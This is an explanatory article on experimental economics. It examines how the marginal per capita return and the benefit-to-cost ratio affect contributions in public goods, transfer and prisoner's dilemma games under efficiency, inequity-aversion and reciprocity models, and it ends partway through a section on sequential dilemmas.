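# Does a higher return make people cooperate more? The benefit-to-cost ratio, efficiency thresholds and contributions to public goods

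## What changes when the return to cooperation rises?

A public goods game is a model of a group whose members can each pay towards something that benefits all of them. Each of n players receives an endowment of money and decides, without knowing what the others choose, how much to put in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r, the multiplier, and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by free-riding, which means contributing nothing while sharing in what the others contribute.

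People in experiments do contribute, and in most experiments they contribute more when the multiplier is higher. It isn't obvious why the multiplier should matter to them, because as long as individual and group interests conflict, a player earns the most money by contributing nothing, whatever the multiplier.

### The payoff and the dominant choice

A unit of money in the pool becomes r units, of which each player receives r/n. Economists call this share the marginal per capita return, or MPCR, written here as m. A player with endowment e who contributes g, in a group whose contributions add up to G, earns

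earnings = e − g + m × G

where G includes the player's own g. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of models of behaviour in games played for money, give this function with m restricted to values between 1/n and 1. Both limits matter.

A player who puts one more unit into the pool gives up 1 and gets back m, so the player loses 1 − m if m is below 1. The loss is the same whatever the others do, because their contributions enter the formula as a separate sum. Contributing zero is therefore a dominant strategy for a selfish player, meaning that it earns the most against every possible combination of choices by the others. If all players are selfish, nobody contributes, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player can gain by departing alone). But each unit contributed returns m to each of the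 n players, or nm in total. If m is above 1/n, that total is more than the unit contributed, so every contribution raises the group's earnings and full contribution maximises them. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) gives the same limits in terms of the multiplier r. There is no dilemma if r is below 1, because contributing brings the group no benefit, or if r is above n, because contributing always benefits the contributor.

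In CORE Econ's classroom version of the public goods game, each student starts with 20 tokens, and the project yields 1.6 tokens for each token put in. In a group of four, m is 1.6/4 = 0.4. If three students put in all 20 tokens and the fourth puts in none, the project pays each student 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens. The three contributors finish with 24 and the free-rider with 44. If the fourth student had also put in 20, all four would have finished with 32.

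### Cost, benefit and their ratio

An increase in m has two effects, and Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, point out that the standard experiment confounds them. Giving becomes cheaper for the giver, and it becomes more valuable to everyone else. For each contributed unit:

- the giver's net cost is 1 − m;
- the benefit to the others is (n − 1)m;
- the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is (n − 1)m / (1 − m), which is the same as (n − 1)r / (n − r).

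The benefit-to-cost ratio is exactly 1 at the lower limit, m = 1/n, and grows without bound as m approaches 1. A recurring case in the literature is a group of four in which m rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The quantities below are for this case with an endowment of 100.

| | m = 0.4 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier r | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Net cost of a contributed unit | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benefit to the three others | 1.2 | 2.4 |
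| b/c | 2 | 12 |
| Each player's earnings if nobody contributes | 100 | 100 |
| Each player's earnings if all contribute everything | 160 | 320 |
| Earnings of a lone free-rider among full contributors | 220 | 340 |
| Earnings of a lone full contributor among free-riders | 40 | 80 |

In two of the ten treatments that Goeree and colleagues ran, a token is worth 5 cents if the player keeps it, and in the pool it pays each of four people, including the giver, 2 cents in one treatment and 4 cents in the other. Doubling the return cuts the giver's net cost from 3 cents to 1 and raises the total benefit to the other three from 6 cents to 12, so the benefit-to-cost ratio rises sixfold, from 2 to 12. In seven of the other eight treatments, the giver's own return differs from the return to each other person, so that cost and benefit could vary independently.

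The ratio b/c rises slowly with m when m is low and steeply when m is high. In a group of four, raising m from 0.4 to 0.5 takes b/c from 2 to 3, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 takes b/c from 7 to 12. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) used groups of three and twelve multipliers from 1.1 to 2.5, which correspond to MPCRs from 0.367 to 0.833 and b/c ratios from about 1.2 to 10. A curve of contributions that flattens against m will therefore flatten even more against b/c, so a reader has to check which of the two is on the axis before judging whether people respond to "the return".

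Group size matters for the same reason. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) had groups of five play a public goods game in which a token was worth one cent if kept and paid half a cent to each member if contributed. Contributing a token cost the contributor half a cent and gave the other four members two cents in total, so b/c was 4. The groups of four in *Is intuition really cooperative?* also had an MPCR of 0.5, but their b/c was 3. Two experiments with the same MPCR can therefore give someone who cares about the group different incentives to contribute.

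The names of these quantities also cause confusion. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, apply the term "marginal per capita return" to the multiplier r itself. *Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2016) calls r the benefit-cost ratio, which counts the giver's own share as part of the benefit and the whole contribution as the cost. By that convention, the ratio in the example above rises from 1.6 to 3.2, whereas the ratio of the net quantities rises from 2 to 12.

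All of this holds for the linear game, in which every unit earns the same return however many units are already in the pool. Hauert and McAvoy note that public goods outside the laboratory are seldom linear. When the return depends on how many people contribute, one more contribution can earn the contributor more than it costs at some levels and less at others, so contributing nothing may no longer be the dominant strategy. Experimenters mostly use the linear case, which is convenient because the cost and benefit of a unit do not depend on what anyone else does.

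### The transfer game and the prisoner's dilemma

The transfer game is a simpler way to offer two players the same choice. Each player decides how much of an endowment to give to the other, and the experimenter multiplies whatever a player gives by k. The giver gets none of it back. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, gave both members of each pair ten cents and set k at 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Each cent given costs the giver one cent and brings the other player k cents, so b/c equals k.

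They describe this as a two-player public goods game, and the conversion is short. With n = 2 a contributed unit costs 1 − m and benefits the other player by m. Setting m/(1 − m) equal to k gives

m = k/(k + 1)

so k = 2 corresponds to an MPCR of 2/3 and k = 10 to one of 10/11. The sums of money differ in scale: a public goods player must contribute k + 1 units to impose on themselves the cost, and confer the benefit, of one transferred unit. The four-player game with m = 0.4 has the same ratio as the transfer game with k = 2, and the game with m = 0.8 has the same ratio as one with k = 12. There is one difference that bears on the interpretation of results. Raising k leaves the cost of giving where it was and increases only the benefit to the other player, whereas raising m changes both.

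A transfer game in which players can give only everything or nothing is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defection is dominant, but both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. If each player starts with ten cents, the payoffs in cents are T = 30, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0 when the multiplier k is 2, and 110, 100, 10 and 0 when k is 10. The higher multiplier raises T and R by the same amount and leaves P and S unchanged, so defecting gains a player ten cents in either game, whatever the partner does.

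Hauert and McAvoy call this last property "equal gains from switching" and show that, in an unstructured population, one linear public goods game among n players is equivalent to each of them playing n − 1 two-player games. In the four-player example with m = 0.4, contributing one unit is equivalent to giving each of the other three players 0.4 at a cost of 0.2 per player. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property. In one with T = 50, R = 40, P = 10 and S = 5, cooperating with a cooperator costs 10 and gives the partner 35 more, a ratio of 3.5, while cooperating with a defector costs 5 and gives the partner 40 more, a ratio of 8. Such a game has no single benefit-to-cost ratio, and a player's response to its payoffs may depend on what the player expects the partner to do.

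### How experimenters vary the return

Whether a response to m is surprising depends on how often people play and with whom. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) had participants in groups of four make a single decision, and compared m = 0.4 and m = 0.8 at an endowment of 100. Because a higher return also makes the group richer if everyone contributes, they added a third condition with m = 0.8 and an endowment of 50. Halving the endowment keeps each person's earnings under full contribution at 160, as with m = 0.4, but it also halves what people earn if nobody contributes.

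Most of the older experiments instead have people play the game about ten times. When groups stay together, which Andreoni called the Partners condition, a selfish player may have a reason to contribute. If all players are known to be selfish and know when the game ends, the prediction is still zero contributions in every round. Nobody contributes in the last round, so contributing in the round before cannot influence anything, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But a selfish player who thinks some of the others might reward cooperation could gain by contributing, and the gain depends on the return. At m = 0.4, a player recovers the loss from contributing one unit if it leads the others to contribute at least 1.5 more units in total later. At m = 0.8, 0.25 units are enough. A rise in contributions among partners when m rises is therefore weak evidence that anyone cares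 about the group.

To stop players from building reputations, Andreoni used a Strangers condition, in which a computer reassigned 20 people to new groups of five after every round and nobody knew who was in their group. Players still saw what their groups contributed, though, and could grow hopeful or bitter about people in general. With only 20 people in the room, a player also had roughly a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one member of the previous round's group again. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) collected thirteen comparisons of the Partners and Strangers conditions and found no consistent difference in giving. Van den Berg and colleagues, whose participants met new partners in each of ten rounds, analysed the first round separately because it was the only one that past play could not have influenced.

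Researchers call all of these "one-shot" except play with fixed partners. The term covers the single decision in Struwe and colleagues' experiment and the ten rounds with changing partners in van den Berg and colleagues'. It also covers the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, who had 32 students make ten decisions on one handout without feedback and then threw a ten-sided die to pick the one that counted.

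That last experiment also differs from the other two in using a within-subjects design, in which every student saw every return. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one return, and the experimenter compares the averages of separate groups. According to *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), a between-subjects comparison gives the average effect on fairly weak assumptions. A within-subjects comparison is more precise and shows how the effect varies from person to person, but it requires that participants stay for all conditions, that their behaviour would not have drifted over time anyway, and that one condition does not affect behaviour in the next. The third requirement is usually the hardest to meet. A person who sees 2 cents and 4 cents on the same sheet can compare them, and may respond to the difference because it is in plain view. Goeree and colleagues'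 students changed 57 of their 320 choices before handing in the sheet.

The between-subjects design also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how each person would respond to a different return. If average contributions rise from 40 to 50 per cent of the endowment, one person in ten may have gone from giving nothing to giving everything, or everyone may have given a little more. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer-game experiment cannot distinguish people who each start cooperating at a fixed ratio from people whose chance of cooperating rises gradually.

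People who expect high contributions from others tend to contribute a lot themselves, but this correlation does not establish that the expectation causes the giving. *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* raises the possibility that someone who has decided to give may simply assume that others will do the same. The strategy method addresses this problem by asking participants what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A person whose stated contributions rise with that average is a conditional cooperator. Because the others' average is fixed for each answer, the method can show whether a higher m changes what someone gives when their expectations cannot change. It also makes participants think through the game in a way they might not have done unprompted, and Struwe and colleagues suspect that this can affect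 an ordinary contribution decision made afterwards.

In a game played only once, a selfish player who understands the payoffs contributes nothing whether m is 0.4 or 0.8. Raising m reduces the loss on each unit contributed from 0.6 to 0.2, but the player still loses by contributing and gives no weight to the extra 1.2 that goes to other people. People do contribute, but a habit of giving half would explain that without making contributions rise with m. For contributions to rise, a motive, a belief or a kind of error must itself change with the return. Struwe and colleagues found no increase in contributions when they doubled m for people who decided only once, so any explanation of the increase found elsewhere must also allow for cases where it doesn't occur.

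## At what ratio should a player who values total welfare contribute?

A player with an efficiency preference is willing to lose money to raise the total that all players earn. Such a player will contribute if the others gain enough, and the gain required depends on the player's welfare weight, a, which is the value they put on one unit of another person's earnings relative to one unit of their own. A selfish player has a weight of 0, and a player who wants to maximize total earnings, regardless of who receives them, has a weight of 1.

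In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) supposed that two bargainers with some sympathy for each other each maximise their own utility plus λ times the other's, where λ is the coefficient of effective sympathy. As the two coefficients rise, the possible agreements narrow towards the one with the highest total utility. An appendix describes a person for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and the fraction shrinks with the social distance between them. This implies that someone may give less weight to anonymous strangers in an experiment than to friends, and so need a higher return to contribute. Edgeworth applied the weight to the other person's utility, whereas the models below apply it to money.

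### The threshold for one player

Suppose a player maximises

utility = own earnings + a × (sum of the others' earnings)

Contributing one unit costs the player 1 − m and brings the other n − 1 players m each. The player's utility therefore changes by

a(n − 1)m − (1 − m)

This is positive when (n − 1)m / (1 − m) exceeds 1/a. The left-hand side is the benefit-to-cost ratio, so the player gains from contributing if b/c is above 1/a and loses if it is below. Solving the same inequality for m gives

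m > 1 / (1 + a(n − 1))

*A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) derives a slightly more general form of this condition. In the transfer game, where b/c equals the multiplier k, the condition reduces to k > 1/a.

In a group of four, a player who gives others' payoffs a weight of 0.25 has a threshold ratio of 4, or an MPCR (m) of about 0.57. At m = 0.4, contributing a unit costs the player 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, which the player values at 0.3, so contributing is not worth it. At m = 0.8, it costs 0.2 and brings the others 2.4, which the player values at 0.6, so contributing is worth it.

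The cost and benefit of a unit stay the same as the player contributes more, so if one unit is worth contributing, the whole endowment is too. A player is indifferent among all possible contributions only if their weight is exactly c/b.

The others' contributions don't affect the player's choice, for a similar reason. They change everyone's earnings, but they add the same amount to the player's utility whether the player contributes or not. With endowments of 100 and m = 0.8, a player who contributes everything while the other three contribute nothing earns 80, and the others earn 180 each. At a weight of 0.25, this gives a utility of 80 + 0.25 × 540 = 215. Contributing nothing would leave all four with 100 and give a utility of 175. If the other three contribute everything, the player's utility is 560 from contributing and 520 from free-riding. Contributing raises the player's utility by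 40 in both cases. Full contribution is therefore a dominant strategy for this player, as contributing nothing is for a selfish one.

Whether a larger group raises or lowers the threshold depends on what the experimenter holds constant. If m stays the same, each new member is one more person who benefits. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a given player switches to full contribution at a group size of 1 + (1 − m)/(am). For a weight of a = 0.1, this is 16 people at m = 0.4 and 3.5 at m = 0.8. If the multiplier r stays the same instead, a larger group reduces each person's share. Going from four players to ten lowers b/c from 2 to about 1.7 at a constant r of 1.6, but raises it from 2 to 6 at a constant m of 0.4.

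In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a game's selfishness level as the smallest weight all players would need to put on total welfare for the best outcome for the group to become an equilibrium. For the public goods game it is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), which equals 1 in a group of four at r = 1.6 and 1/11 at r = 3.2. The corresponding values of c/b are 1/2 and 1/12. They differ because Apt and Schäfer's total includes the player's own earnings. A player who adds total welfare to their own earnings with a weight of 1 counts their own earnings twice and everyone else's once, so a is 1/2. In general, a weight of α on the total corresponds to a = α/(1 + α), which makes the two calculations agree.

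### From one player to a population

People with different weights have different thresholds, so the share who contribute at a given ratio is the share whose weight exceeds c/b. The table shows ten people in groups of four.

| Welfare weight a | Threshold b/c | Threshold m (n = 4) | Contributes at b/c = 2 (m = 0.4) | Contributes at b/c = 12 (m = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two people) | none | none | no | no |
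| 0.05 | 20 | 0.87 | no | no |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.81 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.77 | no | yes |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.69 | no | yes |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.57 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.36 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.27 | yes | yes |

Two of the ten players contribute at a ratio of 2 and six at a ratio of 12, so average contributions rise from 20 to 60 per cent of the endowment. Each person switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything, but the average rises smoothly if the population is large and its weights are spread out. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, estimated a distribution of such weights from people's decision rules. They attributed contributions above the selfish prediction to a few altruistic players and random variation in behaviour.

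The theory predicts that people who can contribute any amount will give either nothing or their full endowment. When the ratio rises, people should move from zero to full contribution, and nobody should move the other way. Capraro and colleagues derive the same pattern for players who care mainly about efficiency. In a within-subjects design, each person should have a single switching point that doesn't depend on what they expect others to do. Halving the cost of giving should have the same effect as doubling the benefit.

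The theory allows average contributions to stay the same when the ratio rises. Doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 in a group of four raises the ratio from 2 to 12, but changes the behaviour only of people whose weights lie between 1/12 and 1/2. If six of the ten people had a weight of 0 and the other four a weight of 0.6, average contributions would be 40 per cent at both returns. A flat response is therefore evidence against the theory only under some assumption about how people's weights are distributed. Goeree and colleagues estimated an average weight of about 0.10, which corresponds to a threshold of 10 and would suggest some increase in contributions between ratios of 2 and 12. The same increase in the ratio also affects a narrower range of weights when the ratio is already high. Going from 2 to 3 adds contributors with weights between 0.33 and 0.5, while going from 11 to 12 adds only those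 with weights between 0.083 and 0.091.

Anderson and colleagues also consider warm glow, a pleasure in giving that doesn't depend on how much good the gift does. Warm glow could produce two peaks even if people don't value what others earn. A player who doesn't care about others' earnings but gets pleasure worth w from each unit contributed will contribute everything when w exceeds 1 − m and nothing otherwise. Raising m can therefore make such a player contribute, but raising k in the transfer game cannot, because it doesn't make giving cheaper.

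### Why some contributions might fall in the middle

Anderson and colleagues regard the all-or-nothing prediction as too stark, and soften it by assuming that people make errors, but make them less often the more they lose by them. A player below the threshold then chooses zero most often and larger amounts progressively less often. Above the threshold the order reverses, and exactly at the threshold every amount is equally likely. Errors of this kind produce some contributions in the middle but cannot produce a peak there, even in a population that mixes people above and below their thresholds, so they could not explain many people giving exactly half.

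One possibility is that concern for others diminishes. Goeree and colleagues observe that someone who would give up 10 cents so that another person gets a dollar may not give up a hundred dollars so that a stranger gets a thousand. With linear utility these are the same decision. They therefore also estimate a Cobb–Douglas utility, in which the player maximises

(1 − β) × ln(own earnings) + β × ln(others' total earnings)

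where β lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes an extra cent worth less to someone who already has more. As the player gives, each further cent becomes more painful to lose and does less good where it goes, so giving can stop partway.

In the transfer game with ten cents each and β = 0.4, a player with this utility who expects nothing from the partner does best to give 1 cent when k is 2 and 3.4 cents when k is 10, and never more than 4 cents however high k goes. Expectations now matter, because a generous partner leaves the player richer and the partner poorer. At k = 2, a player who expects the partner to give 5 cents will give 6.5. This looks like conditional cooperation, though the player has no wish to reward anyone. However, if both players have this utility, give the same amount and expect the same of each other, they earn the same amount. Whether it is worth giving up a cent so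 that the partner gains k cents then doesn't depend on how much they are already giving, so both give everything if k is above 1.5 and nothing if it is below. Diminishing concern therefore leads to intermediate giving here only when the two players give different amounts, or expect to.

Goeree and colleagues' data are some evidence against the linear version. In two of their treatments, a contributed token cost the giver 3 cents and brought others 6 cents in total, so b/c was 2 in both. Students contributed an average of 7.7 of their 25 tokens when all 6 cents went to one person, and 4.9 when three people received 2 cents each. The linear model predicts 6.4 in both cases. The Cobb–Douglas model correctly predicts a lower contribution with three recipients, because they have more money between them than one person does and an extra 6 cents adds proportionally less to it. But the difference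 it predicts is too small, 6.7 against 5.6.

Concern for the worst-off player can also produce contributions in the middle. In the model that Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, propose, a player maximises

(1 − λ) × own earnings + λ × [δ × lowest earnings + (1 − δ) × total earnings]

Here λ (not Edgeworth's coefficient) measures how much the player cares about social welfare as opposed to their own earnings, and δ measures how much the worst-off person counts compared with the total. If δ is 0, the model reduces to the linear one with a = λ.

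In the transfer game, whoever gives less ends up with more. While a player is giving less than the partner, a further unit goes to the worse-off person, and it changes the player's utility by λk + λδ − 1. Once the player is giving more than the partner, the player is the worse-off person, and a further unit changes utility by λ(1 − δ)k − 1, which is less. The player therefore has two thresholds instead of one:

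- below k = 1/λ − δ, the player gives nothing;
- between 1/λ − δ and 1/(λ(1 − δ)), the player gives exactly as much as they expect from the partner;
- above k = 1/(λ(1 − δ)), the player gives everything.

With λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, the thresholds are 3.5 and 8. At the multipliers Capraro and colleagues used, this player would give nothing at 2 and 3, match what they expect the partner to give at 4 and 5, and give everything at 10. If the player is unsure what the partner will give and maximises expected utility, the best amount is a percentile of what they think the partner might give, which is the 20th percentile at k = 4 and the median at k = 5. Giving then rises gradually with the return even if the player's expectations stay the same.

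Charness and Rabin tested these preferences in 29 simple games with 467 participants. People who earned more than the other person put a lot of weight on the other's earnings, but people who earned less, and had not been mistreated by the other person, put almost none. If the same holds in the transfer game, the upper threshold is very high for most people, and many would contribute as much as they expect their partner to, but no more. This is an extrapolation, because the games mostly offered choices between fixed sums for two people and did not vary the return to a contribution.

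### When expectations matter to a player with a fixed weight

A player with linear concern for others can ignore what they contribute only if every unit earns the same return. Anderson and colleagues also analyse a game in which the public good has diminishing returns, so that each player earns

e − g + mG − qG²

where e is the endowment, g the player's contribution, G the total and q a positive constant. When the pool already holds G, a further small contribution returns about m − 2qG per unit to each player. Someone with weight a wants the pool to grow until the benefit-to-cost ratio of a further unit has fallen to 1/a. For example, let four players have m = 0.8 and q = 0.001, and let one of them have a weight of 1/3. The first unit returns 0.8 to each player, a ratio of 12. At a total of 150 a further unit returns 0.5, a ratio of 3, and the player wants to stop there. If the others contribute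 120 between them, the player adds 30, and if they contribute 150 or more, the player adds nothing. The more this player expects from others, the less they give, which is the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does.

The same thing can happen in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs do not come from a simple transfer. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used such a game in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. A lone defector earns T = 7, a lone cooperator earns S = 1, and two defectors earn P = 2 each. Two cooperators earn x each, where x was 3, 4, 5 or 6.

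Against a defector, cooperating gives the player 1 instead of 2 and the partner 7 instead of 2. The player loses 1 and the partner gains 5, so cooperating is worthwhile if a exceeds 1/5, whatever x is. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives the player x instead of 7 and the partner x instead of 1, so it is worthwhile if a exceeds (7 − x)/(x − 1).

| x | Cost of cooperating with a cooperator | Benefit to the partner | Weight needed against a cooperator | Weight needed against a defector |
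|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Charness and colleagues give 1/2 as the upper weight for x = 3, but their payoffs imply a weight of 2 there and 1/2 for x = 5. A weight of 2 means caring twice as much about a stranger's money as about one's own. At x = 3, mutual cooperation does not maximise total earnings, because two cooperators earn 6 between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn 8. Someone who valued both players' earnings equally would therefore want exactly one of them to cooperate.

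The player has a single threshold that holds whatever the partner does only at x = 6. At lower values of x, people with weights between the two thresholds prefer to cooperate with a defector and to defect against a cooperator. Of the ten people in the earlier example, six have weights below 1/5 and defect at every x. The other four cooperate at x = 6 whatever they expect the partner to do, but at x = 5 the people with weights of 0.25 and 0.4 cooperate only if they think the partner is likely enough to defect.

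For a player with a weight of 0.3, cooperating is worthwhile at x = 3 if the chance that the partner cooperates is below about 13 per cent. This limit rises to 19 per cent at x = 4 and 38 per cent at x = 5, and there is no limit at x = 6. A higher x therefore makes this player more willing to cooperate for any given expectation of the partner's cooperation. But participants in the experiment expected more cooperation when x was higher, which gives this player a reason to defect. Cooperation still rose with x, so if people's concern for others is linear, the direct effect of the payoffs must have outweighed the effect of expectations.

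## What do fairness and reciprocity predict when the return rises?

A fixed weight on others' earnings cannot explain conditional cooperation in a linear game, so conditional cooperators must have another motive. Some may dislike earning more or less than others (inequity aversion). Others may want to treat people as kindly or unkindly as those people treat them (reciprocity). With either motive, a higher multiplier could raise contributions by changing what players expect of each other, even if nobody wants to raise total earnings.

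### Why both motives favour matching

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), propose that a player maximises

utility = own earnings − envy × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt × (average amount by which the player is ahead)

Each average is taken over all n − 1 other players. Players who are not ahead count as zero in the first average, and players who are not behind count as zero in the second. Fehr and Schmidt write envy as α and guilt as β, and assume that guilt is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than envy. In a two-player game, a guilt of 0.5 makes the richer player indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. An envy of 4 makes the poorer player willing to give up a dollar to cut the other's earnings by $1.25.

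Everyone in a public goods game receives the same amount from the pool, so two players' earnings differ by as much as their contributions do. If the others all contribute 50, a player who contributes 70 earns less than by contributing 50 and ends up 20 behind each of them. A player who contributes 30 earns more but ends up 20 ahead. If guilt about being ahead outweighs the extra earnings, the best choice is 50. The same reasoning holds if the others all contribute 10 or 100. When every player feels enough guilt, any common contribution is an equilibrium, including zero.

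Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, models reciprocity between two players. A player's kindness depends on how much the partner earns compared with what the player could have let them earn. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting a kindness of −1/2. Each player maximises

utility = own earnings + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

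where the partner's kindness is what the player believes it to be. Because the formula multiplies the two, being kind adds to utility when the partner seems kind and reduces it when the partner seems unkind.

In Rabin's example, two cooperators earn 4X each and two defectors earn X each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 6X and the cooperator earns nothing. If both players expect cooperation, cooperating yields a utility of 4X + 0.75 and defecting yields 6X + 0.25, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when X is below 1/4. If both expect defection, defecting yields X − 0.25 and cooperating yields −0.75, so mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever X is. A fixed concern for the partner could not produce both equilibria, because someone willing to give up 2X so that a cooperator gets 4X more would also give up X so that a defector gets 5X more.

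When a player's partner has no choice but to cooperate, Rabin's model predicts that the player will defect, because forced cooperation isn't kind. The player may still cooperate in Fehr and Schmidt's model, which considers only what each player earns.

### Does a response to the return reveal a concern for efficiency?

In their paper on the transfer game, Capraro and colleagues argue that neither fairness nor reciprocity makes people respond directly to the benefit-to-cost ratio. A player who wants to match the partner has a reason to give more at a higher ratio only if the partner is likely to give more too, for instance because the partner cares about efficiency. If cooperation rises with the ratio, some people must either have efficiency preferences or expect others to have them. Capraro and colleagues add that because people's expectations differ, these motives should spread contributions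 over many levels and give no reason to expect peaks at particular amounts.

This is right about players who are already willing to match, provided they are sure what the others will do. But the return also determines who is willing. Suppose the others all contribute the same amount and a player considers contributing one unit less. In the public goods game, this saves the player 1 − m and puts them one unit further ahead of everyone else. The player therefore matches the others only if

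guilt ≥ 1 − m

In the transfer game, keeping back one unit saves the player 1 and costs the partner k, which puts the player 1 + k further ahead. The condition becomes

guilt ≥ 1/(1 + k)

Fehr and Schmidt suggest that roughly 30 per cent of people have a guilt of 0, 30 per cent have a guilt of 0.25 and 40 per cent have a guilt of 0.6. They chose these figures to fit experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing.

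| Game | b/c | Guilt needed to match | Share of people with enough guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, n = 4, m = 0.4 | 2 | 0.60 | 40% (exactly at the limit) |
| Public goods, n = 4, m = 0.8 | 12 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Transfer, k = 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Transfer, k = 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 70% |

A person with a guilt of 0.25 who expects the other three to contribute 50 each, whatever the return, gives nothing at m = 0.4 and 50 at m = 0.8. They don't care about the total or think that anyone else does. The model also predicts a cluster of people who give nothing because they feel too little guilt, and this cluster shrinks as the return rises.

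Uncertainty about the partner adds another direct effect. In the transfer game, the best amount is again a percentile of what the player thinks the partner might give, as with Charness and Rabin's preferences. As a fraction, this percentile is

(guilt − 1/(1 + k)) / (envy + guilt)

For a player with a guilt of 0.6 and an envy of 1, the best gift is the 17th percentile of what they think the partner might give when k = 2, and the 32nd percentile when k = 10. If they think the partner is equally likely to give any amount from 0 to 10 cents, they give 1.7 cents when k = 2 and 3.2 cents when k = 10.

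One could defend the argument by treating guilt as a kind of efficiency preference, but only for a player who is ahead of everyone. Such a player behaves exactly like someone with a fixed welfare weight of guilt / [(n − 1)(1 − guilt)]. For a guilt of 0.25 in a group of four, the weight is 1/9 and the threshold ratio is 9. Once the player's earnings fall to the others' level, the equivalence ends, because contributing another unit would put the player behind. A rise in cooperation is thus evidence that people care about what others earn, but they may do so only while they are ahead.

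Group size could help to separate the two motives. The guilt needed to match depends only on m, whereas an efficiency preference responds to b/c, which rises with group size if m stays the same. *Translucent Players* (2016) also finds that Fehr and Schmidt's model makes no clear prediction about group size. (It gives the guilt condition as (1 − m)/m, but keeping back one unit widens the gap in earnings by 1, not by m.)

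Other evidence also suggests that inequity aversion can't be the whole explanation. *Translucent Players* cites an experiment in which over 90 per cent of people preferred giving a dollar to a stranger to burning it, although burning it would have kept the two people equal. According to Capraro and colleagues' review of models of behaviour, inequity aversion was consistent with 75 per cent of the choices in Charness and Rabin's experiments, while a positive concern for both people's earnings was consistent with 97 per cent.

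### What the argument gets right about reciprocity

The argument works better for Rabin's model. In a transfer game where players give everything or nothing, cooperating with a cooperator costs the whole endowment and has a kindness of 1/2, whatever k is. Raising k from 2 to 10 can therefore affect a reciprocal player only by changing what the players expect.

Raising m does have a direct effect. In a two-player public goods game, raising m from 0.6 to 0.8 halves what a player loses by contributing, so a weaker wish to reciprocate is enough to make them contribute. Charness and colleagues make the same point about their prisoner's dilemma, where a higher payoff from mutual cooperation reduces what a player gives up by cooperating without making cooperation any less kind.

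Under Rabin's formula, however, players who can give any part of their endowment don't match intermediate amounts. A player gives everything if they expect sufficiently more than half from the partner, and nothing otherwise, because giving half counts as neutral and a neutral gift creates no wish to reciprocate. Letting players give any amount extends the model beyond the games Rabin defined it for, which have two players and a finite number of choices, and the result doesn't cover groups of four.

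Other models of reciprocity do give k a direct effect. The review by Capraro and colleagues describes one by Levine (1998), in which the weight a player puts on a partner's earnings is an average of the player's own altruism and the partner's. Suppose a player has an altruism of 0.1 and counts it twice as heavily as the partner's. If the partner's altruism is 0.5, the weight is 0.23, so the player gives when k exceeds 4.3. If the partner is selfish, the weight is 0.067, so the player gives only when k exceeds 15. For any given expectation about the partner, the player gives once k passes a threshold, and that threshold is lower when the player expects the partner to be more altruistic.

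### Responses when the partner's choice is known

If the return mattered only through expectations, it should stop mattering once a player knows what the partner has done. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) asked participants how they would respond to a partner who had already cooperated or defected, in eight games with different payoffs. Two cooperators always earned 500 tokens each. A second mover who defected on a cooperator gained 100 or 300 tokens, and the first mover lost between 320 and 480. In prisoner's dilemma notation, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that the second mover will reciprocate cooperation if their guilt exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), which is 1/(1 + k) in the transfer game.

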